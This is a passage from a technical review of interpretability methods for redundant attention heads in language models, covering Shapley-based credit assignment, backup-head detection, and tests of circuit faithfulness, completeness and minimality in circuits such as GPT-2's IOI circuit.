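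In the two-head game, the order alone determines the scores. If P comes first with probability r, the scores are (r, 1 − r), so a researcher who always puts P first gets (1, 0) by assumption. The three-head game shows how much the choice of order matters.

| Orders allowed | U | P | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (Shapley value) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| P before B | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| U, P, B only (distal) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
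| B, P, U only (proximate) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Requiring only that P come before B gives a sensible result. U keeps its Shapley value, and P gets all the credit it would otherwise share with its backup. Using the full order of the network gives U either all the credit or none.

Ordering a transformer's heads by layer doesn't give the order needed here, which puts primary heads before backups. Name-mover 10.0 is in a later layer than backups 9.0 and 9.7 and in the same layer as four others, so a distal ordering by layer would put some backups before a primary head. *shapr* (2025), a software package for computing asymmetric Shapley values, relies on the user to supply at least a partial causal ordering. For the related causal Shapley values, the user must also specify which groups of features are subject to confounding, meaning that a hidden common cause affects several features.

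Another approach treats the connections between heads as the players. If B is a dormant backup, three connections matter: P to the answer, B to the answer, and P to B. The last one keeps B inactive, so cutting it makes B behave as if P were missing.

| Working connections | Payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| P→answer | 1 |
| B→answer | 1 |
| P→B | 0 |
| P→answer and B→answer | 1 |
| P→answer and P→B | 1 |
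| B→answer and P→B | 0 |
| All three | 1 |

The ordinary Shapley value of this game gives 5/6 to P→answer, 1/3 to B→answer and −1/6 to P→B. Adding up the credit for each head's outgoing connections gives P 2/3 and B 1/3. If the heads were duplicates, P→B would have no effect and each head would get 1/2. Edge-based credit can therefore separate a primary head from its backup without giving up symmetry, because cutting individual connections produces different payoffs for a backup than for a duplicate. Researchers need to know the connections and be able to cut each one separately, which they can do in a transformer. But GPT-2 small has roughly 32,500 connections, so they would have to limit the game to a few heads first.

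The Myerson value, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1977, uses a graph of which players can communicate. If a coalition splits into disconnected parts, its payoff is the sum of the parts' separate payoffs. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this adjusted game. The scores in each connected group add up to that group's payoff, and removing a link changes the scores of the two players it joined by the same amount.

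This rule doesn't distinguish a backup from an active head. If P and B are linked, each gets 1/2. If they aren't, the rule counts the pair's payoff as 1 + 1 = 2 and gives each head 1, although the model produces only one answer. The graph also has little effect in a transformer if every head is linked to every head in later layers. Any coalition with heads in at least two layers is then connected, so the graph can change the payoffs only of coalitions within a single layer.

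| Rule | What the researcher must know | Score for P and its backup B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Shapley | A weight for each head | (1/4, 3/4) with weights of 3 and 1 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | Which head should come first | (1, 0) with P first |
| Edge-based Shapley | The connections, and the effect of cutting each one | (2/3, 1/3) |
| Myerson | Which heads have a link | (1/2, 1/2) with a link |
| Responsibility | Which head responds to which | (1, 0) |

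### Pinning possible backups

Researchers usually don't know in advance which heads will respond. To handle this, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) adapt actual causation in *Slaying the Hydra*. They borrow the term "witness" for a later component that they pin to its original value while patching others. They then average the effect over many random choices of components to patch and witnesses to pin.

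They first tested the idea on the IOI heads in GPT-2 small. Patching each group in the ordinary way gave effects of 0.74 for the backups and 0.14 for the name-movers, so the backups appeared much more important. Averaging over witnesses reversed the order, to 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name-movers. The size of the original gap depends on the ablation. With zero ablation, Gong and colleagues found joint effects of 0.30 for the backups and 0.28 for the name-movers. The backups' remaining 0.60 also reflects that, as a group, they are somewhat active in the intact model.

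Sampling enough combinations takes too much compute for large models, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues also used gradient descent to learn a ranking of heads. The method starts by patching large sets of heads, which can include both a primary head and its backup, and gradually moves to smaller ones. This worked better than training on single heads in all three models they tested. On Llama 3.1 8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately.

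Pinning witnesses was less useful in this larger comparison. Pinning every eligible head made the rankings worse on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3 1.7B, it found heads that were more specific to the task, but removing them did less damage to the behaviour. Patching large sets already exposes some of the same interactions, which may explain why pinning often added little. The GPT-2 example is good evidence that pinning can rank primary heads above their backups, but it doesn't show that pinning finds better circuits in general.

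### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues start from a known primary head or group of heads and search for its backups. Their method, conditional co-ablation, removes the primary set S and ranks each remaining head by how much its ablation effect grows. It uses changes in the model's logits for the whole vocabulary. For a candidate head u,

d<sub>u</sub> = logits of the intact model − logits without u,

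d<sub>u|S</sub> = logits without S − logits without S and u.

The score is

growth<sub>u</sub> = E(d<sub>u|S</sub>) − E(d<sub>u</sub>),

E(d) = average over prompts of Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub>(d<sub>k</sub> − d̄)²,

where p<sub>k</sub> is the intact model's probability for token k and d̄ is the average of the changes, weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting d̄ ignores any change that raises or lowers every logit equally, since such a change doesn't affect the prediction.

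Subtracting E(d<sub>u</sub>) matters because a head with a large effect after the primary heads are removed may have had a large effect all along. In the two-head game, removing P raises B's effect from 0 to 1, while an irrelevant head's effect stays at 0.

Scoring all 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small takes 283 runs over the prompts, plus the intact run. Llama 3.1 8B took about six minutes on one GPU with 48 prompts.

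### Why the intact model may not be enough

To prove that single-head measurements of the intact model can miss a backup, Gong and colleagues construct an example with a primary path, a backup and an idle head. The two paths contribute

[q + (1 − q)a] × w

to the logits, where q is 1 if the primary path is working, a is the backup's activation, and w is the change that produces the answer. The idle head has the same activation as the backup but doesn't appear in the formula.

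When q is 1, the contribution is w regardless of a. The backup and the idle head therefore have the same activation, zero gradient and no effect when ablated, so no score based on these measurements can distinguish them. When q is 0, the contribution becomes a × w, so ablating the backup removes the answer, while ablating the idle head still has no effect.

The proof covers measurements of one head at a time and a perfectly dormant backup, so it doesn't rule out using relationships between heads. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of each head's output followed that of the name-movers across prompts. This ranking found the IOI backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation did, without removing anything.

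A second result connects the method to interactions. Before the squaring in E, the growth in a head's effect is exactly

d<sub>u|S</sub> − d<sub>u</sub> = Σ<sub>R</sub> I<sub>R∪{u}</sub>,

where R ranges over the non-empty subsets of S and I is the Harsanyi dividend of the damage. The growth thus adds up all the interactions, of every size, between the candidate and the removed heads.

Those interactions can cancel. In the damage version of the three-head game, the pair P and B has a dividend of 1, the pair U and B has 0, and all three heads together have −1. Removing P exposes B, with a growth of 1. Removing both U and P gives a growth of 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, because B can't do anything without U. A primary set that includes a head the backup depends on can therefore hide the backup completely.

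### How well it finds backups

The main test was whether the method could recover the eight documented backups of the IOI circuit. The score below is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head.

| Ranking | Model measured | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single-ablation effect | Intact | 0.603 |
| GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Output size follows the name-movers' | Intact | 0.93 |
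| Ablation effect | Name-movers removed | 0.758 |
| Change in GradDrop score | Both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

These figures come from the paper's full text; one version of its abstract gives 0.815 for the best attribution method on the intact model. The results strongly support comparing the two states of the model, but they support the particular score less strongly, since the change in GradDrop does about as well. Adding up only the interactions between pairs of heads also reached 0.927, so interactions among three or more heads contributed little here.

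Only eight of the 141 candidates were documented backups, so even with a score of 0.941, just four of the eight top-ranked heads were on that list. The labels may also favour the method, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name-movers. To check this, Gong and colleagues selected five weak name-moving heads using only the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on these heads, compared with 0.444 for single ablation, although three of the five were also on the original list.

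The score depends heavily on the choice of primary set. Removing sets matched to the name-movers in depth and damage gave a score of about 0.40, and removing the induction heads gave 0.36. When Gong and colleagues added unrelated heads to the correct set, the score fell from 0.92 with one extra head to 0.74 with four. Leaving heads out did less harm, since using a single name-mover as the set still gave 0.94. Finding the primary set is a separate problem, but it need not be circular. In the IOI circuit, attention to the right name, a test for copying and the size of each head's direct contribution were enough to identify the three name-movers.

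To test whether the selected heads carry out the repair, Gong and colleagues then removed the name-movers and froze the top eight heads at their intact outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. But a larger fall doesn't necessarily mean a better list. Freezing the heads whose output size followed the name-movers' lowered the logit difference by 1.97, although only three of those eight were documented backups.

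Adding the top eight heads to the primary circuit also made it respond more like the full model when the name-movers were removed. The gap between their responses, called incompleteness, fell from 0.47 to 0.24, though the same abstract gives 0.75 and 0.21. Adding random heads left the gap at 0.50. When heads were instead ranked only by their effect after the removal, adding the top ones reduced the gap further, to 0.18, even though that ranking was much worse at finding the known backups.

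In another experiment relevant to whether these backups switch on, Gong and colleagues weakened the name-movers in steps of 25% and measured the average damage from ablating one backup.

| Name-mover output removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from ablating a backup | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

The damage rises in almost equal steps, which is closer to the straight line that Ahmad and colleagues found than to a switch. Backups 9.0 and 9.7 can't change their output in this experiment, because none of the name-movers is in an earlier layer. Any growth in their effect must come from how later components process that output.

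### Other mechanisms and models

Growth scores are less informative outside the IOI backups. Gong and colleagues tested four groups of primary heads (name-movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads) on three types of prompt each. They compared each candidate's growth score with the extra damage from freezing it after the primary heads were removed. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 tests, but its mean was only 0.123. By group, it ranged from 0.03 for duplicate-token heads to 0.20 for name-movers. Growth is therefore some evidence that a head carries out repair, but not enough to identify such heads reliably.

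They also tested eight models other than GPT-2, from Pythia 160M to Llama 3.1 8B. None has a documented list of backups, so they measured how much removing heads damaged a behaviour instead. They gave the models random sequences of tokens that repeated once, took each model's four strongest induction heads as the primary set, and removed ten more heads chosen by each method. The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random heads in all eight models, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia 160M to 22 times as much in Qwen2.5 7B.

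Random heads are an easy baseline to beat, though. In three of the eight models, removing the heads selected by single ablation did more damage than removing those selected by conditional co-ablation. Averaged over model families, GradDrop also did slightly better than conditional co-ablation, at 6.9 times the random damage compared with 6.7. Extra damage is also weak evidence that the selected heads are backups, since removing any other component important to the behaviour would do damage too.

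### Taking the smallest contribution

Zheng and Raskutti developed MinShap to find redundant features. It scores a head by its smallest marginal contribution to any coalition, so a head that adds nothing to even one coalition counts as redundant. This is almost the opposite of conditional co-ablation, which looks for a situation in which a head becomes important.

Zheng and Raskutti give the example of a chain, X<sub>1</sub> → X<sub>2</sub> → X<sub>3</sub> → Y. The Shapley values of the three features are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. The first two are above zero because X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> help predict Y when X<sub>3</sub> is missing. But neither adds anything once X<sub>3</sub> is known, so the smallest contribution of each is zero and MinShap keeps only X<sub>3</sub>. In simulations with 20 features, MinShap chose more consistent sets of features than leave-one-out did in all four types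 of model tested.

The method depends on null monotonicity, the condition that a head that adds nothing to a coalition still adds nothing as that coalition grows. If this holds and no contribution is negative, a head's smallest contribution across coalitions is zero exactly when its leave-one-out effect is zero.

| Game | Null monotonicity | Smallest contribution | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
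| Two-head (P, B) | Holds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Three-head (U, P, B) | Fails | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

In the two-head game, MinShap gives both heads a score of zero. This is correct for each head separately, since the model can do without either one, but removing both would destroy the behaviour. Zheng and Raskutti note that selecting features one at a time gives the smallest sufficient set only under uniqueness assumptions, and here there are two such sets, P alone and B alone. In the three-head game, even the indispensable head U scores zero, because it adds nothing to the empty coalition.

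Zheng and Raskutti acknowledge that null monotonicity may fail in circuits with strong redundancy, nonlinear interactions or components that reorganize after an ablation. The toy games suggest that redundancy alone does not cause this failure, since the condition fails only in the game where heads also depend on one another.

They didn't test MinShap on attention heads, but the IOI measurements of ten heads by Aghilar and colleagues include the scores it would use, labeled "unique" contributions. The three name-mover heads, which write the answer, all have negative scores, so MinShap would discard them.

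## Testing circuits that contain redundant paths

After scoring individual heads, many studies select a set of them, C, and propose it as the circuit for a behaviour. When Wang and colleagues published the IOI circuit, they set three tests for such a claim, each of which is a condition on the payoff function.

- **Faithfulness:** v(C) is close to v(N), so the circuit alone performs about as well as the whole model.
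- **Completeness:** v(C∖K) is close to v(N∖K) for every set K inside C, so the circuit and the model still perform alike after losing the same heads.
- **Minimality:** for every head i in C, there is a set K of other circuit heads for which v(C∖K) and v(C∖(K ∪ {i})) clearly differ, so each head matters in at least one state of the circuit.

In the three-head game, {U, P} is faithful because it achieves 1, the same as all three heads. But it isn't complete, because removing K = {P} leaves the circuit with only U, which achieves 0, while the model still has U and B, which achieve 1. The full set {U, P, B} is faithful and complete because it is the whole model. It is also minimal because removing U destroys the behaviour, removing P does so once B is gone, and removing B does so once P is gone.

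Completeness and minimality are both null player conditions. A circuit C is complete when all the heads outside it, merged into one player, form a null player. C is minimal when no head is a null player in the game among C's own heads. Faithfulness covers only the merged player's contribution when all of C is working, so it can miss a backup.

The freedom to choose K also matters for minimality. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) counts a connection as unnecessary if removing it alone doesn't significantly change the circuit's performance. By that standard, both P and B are unnecessary.

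### How the IOI circuit scores

With only the circuit active, GPT-2 small kept 87% of its logit difference of 3.56, leaving a gap of 0.46. Wang and colleagues compared this with a simpler circuit that left out the backups, the negative name-movers and a few other heads. The simpler circuit was more faithful despite these known omissions, with a gap of only 0.1. Backups raise the logit difference and negative heads lower it, so the effects of leaving out both may partly cancel.

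A full test of completeness would require trying 67 million sets K. Wang and colleagues first tried random sets and sets of all the heads in a role, and found only small gaps for the 26-head circuit but large ones for the simpler circuit. They then built K greedily, adding one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. This produced gaps of up to 3.09 for the 26-head circuit and similarly large ones for the simpler circuit. The 26-head circuit, the best-documented circuit in a language model, is therefore incomplete by the paper's strictest test. The greedily built sets mixed heads from several roles, and Wang and colleagues usually could not interpret them.

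Listing the backups still narrows the gap between circuit and model. When Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers from both, the gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.30 for the documented circuit, which includes them. Conditional co-ablation reduced it further. The 26-head circuit also passed the minimality test, though some heads only just did. With a suitable K, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its value in the intact model.

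### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces incompleteness to the way researchers search for circuits. The paper sorts connections between components into three kinds of gate. In the simplest case, two connections lead into one component, which affects the output directly.

| Gate | Effect with neither, one or both connections | Noising one connection | Denoising one connection |
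|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |

Noising starts with both connections intact, so breaking either one disables an AND gate but leaves an OR gate working. If both connections start corrupted, as in denoising, restoring either one activates an OR gate but not an AND gate.

Many search methods corrupt connections one at a time and leave the unimportant ones corrupted. In an OR gate, corrupting the first connection doesn't change the output, so the search discards it. The output then depends on the second connection, so the search keeps it. Which connection the search finds therefore depends on the order in which it tests them. Methods that estimate every effect with a gradient find neither connection, because they hold the other one at its clean value. Denoising methods similarly miss connections in AND gates.

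Chen and colleagues therefore search for one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then compare the two. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The two circuits need to be about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains ADDER connections that the denoising circuit was too small to include, and these are mislabeled as AND.

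Their account of sequential search implies another error. Noising keeps only one half of an OR gate, while denoising finds both, so the half that appears in both circuits is mislabeled as an ADDER. The labels should be more accurate when a method tests every connection against the same background.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the effects of removing connections matched their AND, OR and ADDER labels on average. Removing two AND connections into the same component did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR connection did little damage. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles.

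Chen and colleagues build a single circuit by adding the noising and denoising objectives together. They tested this with three search methods on three tasks, using circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing the combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, especially with the gradient method. The combined circuit was about as faithful as one found by noising alone, and more faithful than one found by denoising alone. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) has since adopted the combined search. Like noising and denoising of single heads, the combined search can still miss a dormant backup unless the researcher removes the primary head first.

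The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, two runs differed on average by about 22 fewer connections with sequential search, 5 fewer with gradients and 90 fewer with a learned mask. Chen and colleagues attribute this to recovering whole OR gates. The mask result is weaker evidence, because the combined version averages two separately trained masks, and averaging reduces random variation even without OR gates.

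Chen and colleagues define completeness differently, counting a circuit as complete if performance collapses when the whole circuit is removed from the model. This tests only one set, K = C. In the three-head game, removing {U, P} leaves B alone with a payoff of 0, so {U, P} passes even though it omits the backup, and {U} passes too. Passing this test shows that removing the circuit disables the behaviour, which makes the circuit a winning coalition of the dual game, but it doesn't show that the circuit includes every path.

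A search for a second circuit can miss a backup that shares parts with the first, because removing the first circuit removes those parts too. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a circuit's connections in each of four models, reran the search on the rest, and found almost nothing that could do the task. This is good evidence against a separate, compact second circuit, but weaker evidence against a backup that shares some of the first circuit's parts. The paper also leaves open the possibility of a larger, more distributed backup.

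### When removing more heads does less damage

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a theorem that relates the damage from ablating a set of heads A to the damage from ablating each one separately. With v* for damage, as in the dual game, it states

v*(A) = Σ<sub>i∈A</sub> v*({i}) + Σ<sub>T⊆A, |T|≥2</sub> I<sub>T</sub>,

where I<sub>T</sub> is the Harsanyi dividend of the damage. For two heads, it is the joint damage minus the two separate damages.

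The faithfulness gap v(N) − v(C) is the damage from ablating everything outside C. For the IOI circuit, this includes every interaction among the 118 outside heads, as well as each head's interaction with the rest of the model when ablated alone, so no list of single-head scores can predict the gap.

Their example from another task involves early MLPs in GPT-2 small. The model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and should prefer endings above 32. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This interaction indicates that the two MLPs partly compensate for each other.

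The IOI task gave a stranger result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced heads' outputs with those from three-name sentences, on 1,000 prompt pairs.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating only the circuit, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, pushing the model towards the wrong name. The payoff is therefore non-monotonic, meaning that adding heads to a coalition can lower it.

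A single ranking of heads is an unreliable guide to what to remove. If the circuit and the outside heads are treated as two players, their Shapley values are 3.50 and 0.18. The 0.18 is the average of the outside heads' effects with and without the circuit, which are +1.44 and −1.08 in some order, so the outside heads look nearly irrelevant even though their effect is large in both cases. A leave-one-out ranking avoids this averaging, but it measures each head's effect only when the other heads are working.

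Redundant paths also make faithfulness scores harder to interpret. Measured from the fully ablated model, the circuit alone recovers (3.68 − 1.44)/3.68, or 61%, of the model's performance, and the outside heads alone recover −29%. The 87% from 2022 isn't comparable, because Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, kept each head only at selected words, and divided by the intact logit difference. Scores can also exceed 100%. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a circuit of 189 heads that did better alone than the intact model, under both resample and mean ablation. That circuit fails to match the model's behavior, even though its score looks excellent as a share of the model's performance.

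*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates a related problem with pruning, using a small logical network. One unit outputs the right answer, two others output the same unrelated bit, and the network takes the XOR of all three, so the two unrelated bits cancel. Removing only one of those two units spoils the answer, so pruning one unit at a time stops with all three, although removing both would leave a correct circuit of one unit. Pruning can't get stuck this way if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

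The three-head game meets that condition, yet pruning still loses a backup. It removes P or B, whichever it tests first, and leaves a faithful two-head circuit that can't be made smaller. Hadad and colleagues would call this circuit minimal and reject {U, P, B}, which Wang and colleagues' test accepts. Researchers who call a circuit minimal should therefore specify whether they mean it has no redundant components or no irrelevant ones.

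### Testing groups against random groups

Backups can make single heads look unimportant, so it makes sense to test groups. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped heads that tend to focus sharply on the same inputs, zeroed each group, and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random groups of the same size. The prompts were artificial repeated sequences or natural text. Loss is the model's prediction error, and the target logit is the raw score of the right token.

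| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change in loss, random groups | Change in target logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 |
| Pythia 1B, artificial | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 |

Xu accepts the first four groups of heads as circuits, though the second only weakly, and rejects the fifth because removing it improved the model's predictions. Since the fifth group had passed a careful statistical check before the ablation, this result is good evidence that heads can be active together without performing a function together.

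In the fourth test, the target logit fell by 3.00 but the loss rose by only about 0.05. This doesn't establish Xu's interpretation that later components reconstruct most of the missing output. Loss is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, minus the target logit, so the first term must have fallen by about 2.95. Lowering every logit by about 3 would also lower that term by about 3, without changing any prediction. Accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the group matters, but the gap between the logit drop and the loss increase doesn't measure redundancy.

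Removing the OLMoE group shows the same thing, since it lowered the target logit but improved the loss. Xu sensibly recommends reporting loss, accuracy and target logit together, but should not also recommend treating the target logit as the main indicator. A logit difference is safer because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it.

The first test also has a non-monotonic payoff. Removing five heads from OLMo's first layer raised the loss by 1.85, while removing all 16 raised it by only 1.78. Xu concludes that the other 11 heads contribute nothing or duplicate the five. But removing random groups of five from those 11 raised the loss by 0.60 on average, so at least some of them matter while the original five are present. They may raise the loss once those five are removed, like the outside heads in the IOI experiment. The intact model got only 1% of these prompts right, so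 there was little behaviour to explain.

### Testing what a head carries

We can know that a group of components matters without knowing what it does. Researchers often support a claim about a head's role by showing that ablating it impairs the model, that a simple classifier can read the relevant information from its output, and that restoring the output repairs the damage. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) adds a fourth test. If a head's output signals addition, moving that output into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

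Quirke studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and times. Head 0.0 in Qwen2.5 7B was one of the most promising, on questions about adding and subtracting times. Restoring its output on the words of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. Moving its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but a control that kept the computation the same raised it by 1.338. The head's output seems to carry general information about its source prompt rather than an instruction to add.

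Quirke reports in detail on eight heads or groups that passed the repair test on prompt words, and none of them passed the transfer test. The two results differed sharply for some of them, such as head 25.12 of Mistral 7B on dates, where restoration repaired all the damage but transfer changed the log-probability by only 0.001. Restoring an ablated head's output at every word must repair all the damage, whatever the output contains, so the repair test shows only where in the text the model needs the head.

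The heads may still carry an instruction despite these failures. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. As a check, Quirke inserted a direction already known to convey a task. This raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite task. The method may be too weak to override an explicit request.

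The transfer test for a backup head must be run with the primary heads removed. To show that a dormant head takes over copying names, a researcher could remove the name-movers on a prompt about Mary, save the backup's output, and insert it into a run on a prompt about Alice, also with the name-movers removed. If the backup copies names, this should move the answer towards "Mary" more than inserting an unrelated head's output would.

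### What a study should report

A study that reports only a circuit's faithfulness leaves out the measurements that would reveal a backup. At a minimum, it should give four raw payoffs: for the intact model, the circuit alone, the heads outside the circuit alone, and the model with all the heads ablated. These expose a non-monotonic payoff and let readers calculate faithfulness on any scale. The study should also specify the players, the replacement values, the prompts, the metric, and whether later heads recompute their outputs.

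Researchers should report single-head scores from both noising and denoising, and label which is which. To look for backups, they should also remove each role in turn from both the circuit and the intact model, and compare how the two then perform. This takes only seven pairs of measurements for the IOI circuit, but the greedy search shows that it can miss large gaps. The paper should therefore give the largest gap found and describe how extensively the researchers searched. If removing each role reveals no backup, the paper should report that result, which others can check, rather than claim that no backup exists, which would require testing every K.

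Comparisons with random groups need enough groups. If a circuit is no different from five random groups, it still has a one-in-six chance of doing more damage than all of them, and it takes 19 groups to lower that chance to one in 20. The random groups should match the circuit in size and depth, and preferably in the damage they do, as in Gong and colleagues' controls. Papers should report the size of the effect alongside any measure of statistical significance. Xu's group of ten OLMo heads raised the loss by 36 standard deviations more than the random groups did, mainly because the random groups' effects varied so little.

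Averages should be reported with results for individual prompts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* checks whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other on a prompt, which can reveal differences that don't show up in an average. Quirke recommends stating the exact evidence for each claim about a component's role. For example, ablation experiments can show that ablating backup head 10.2 does more damage once the name-movers are removed, but the claim that this head takes over copying the name also needs evidence about what it writes when they are removed.
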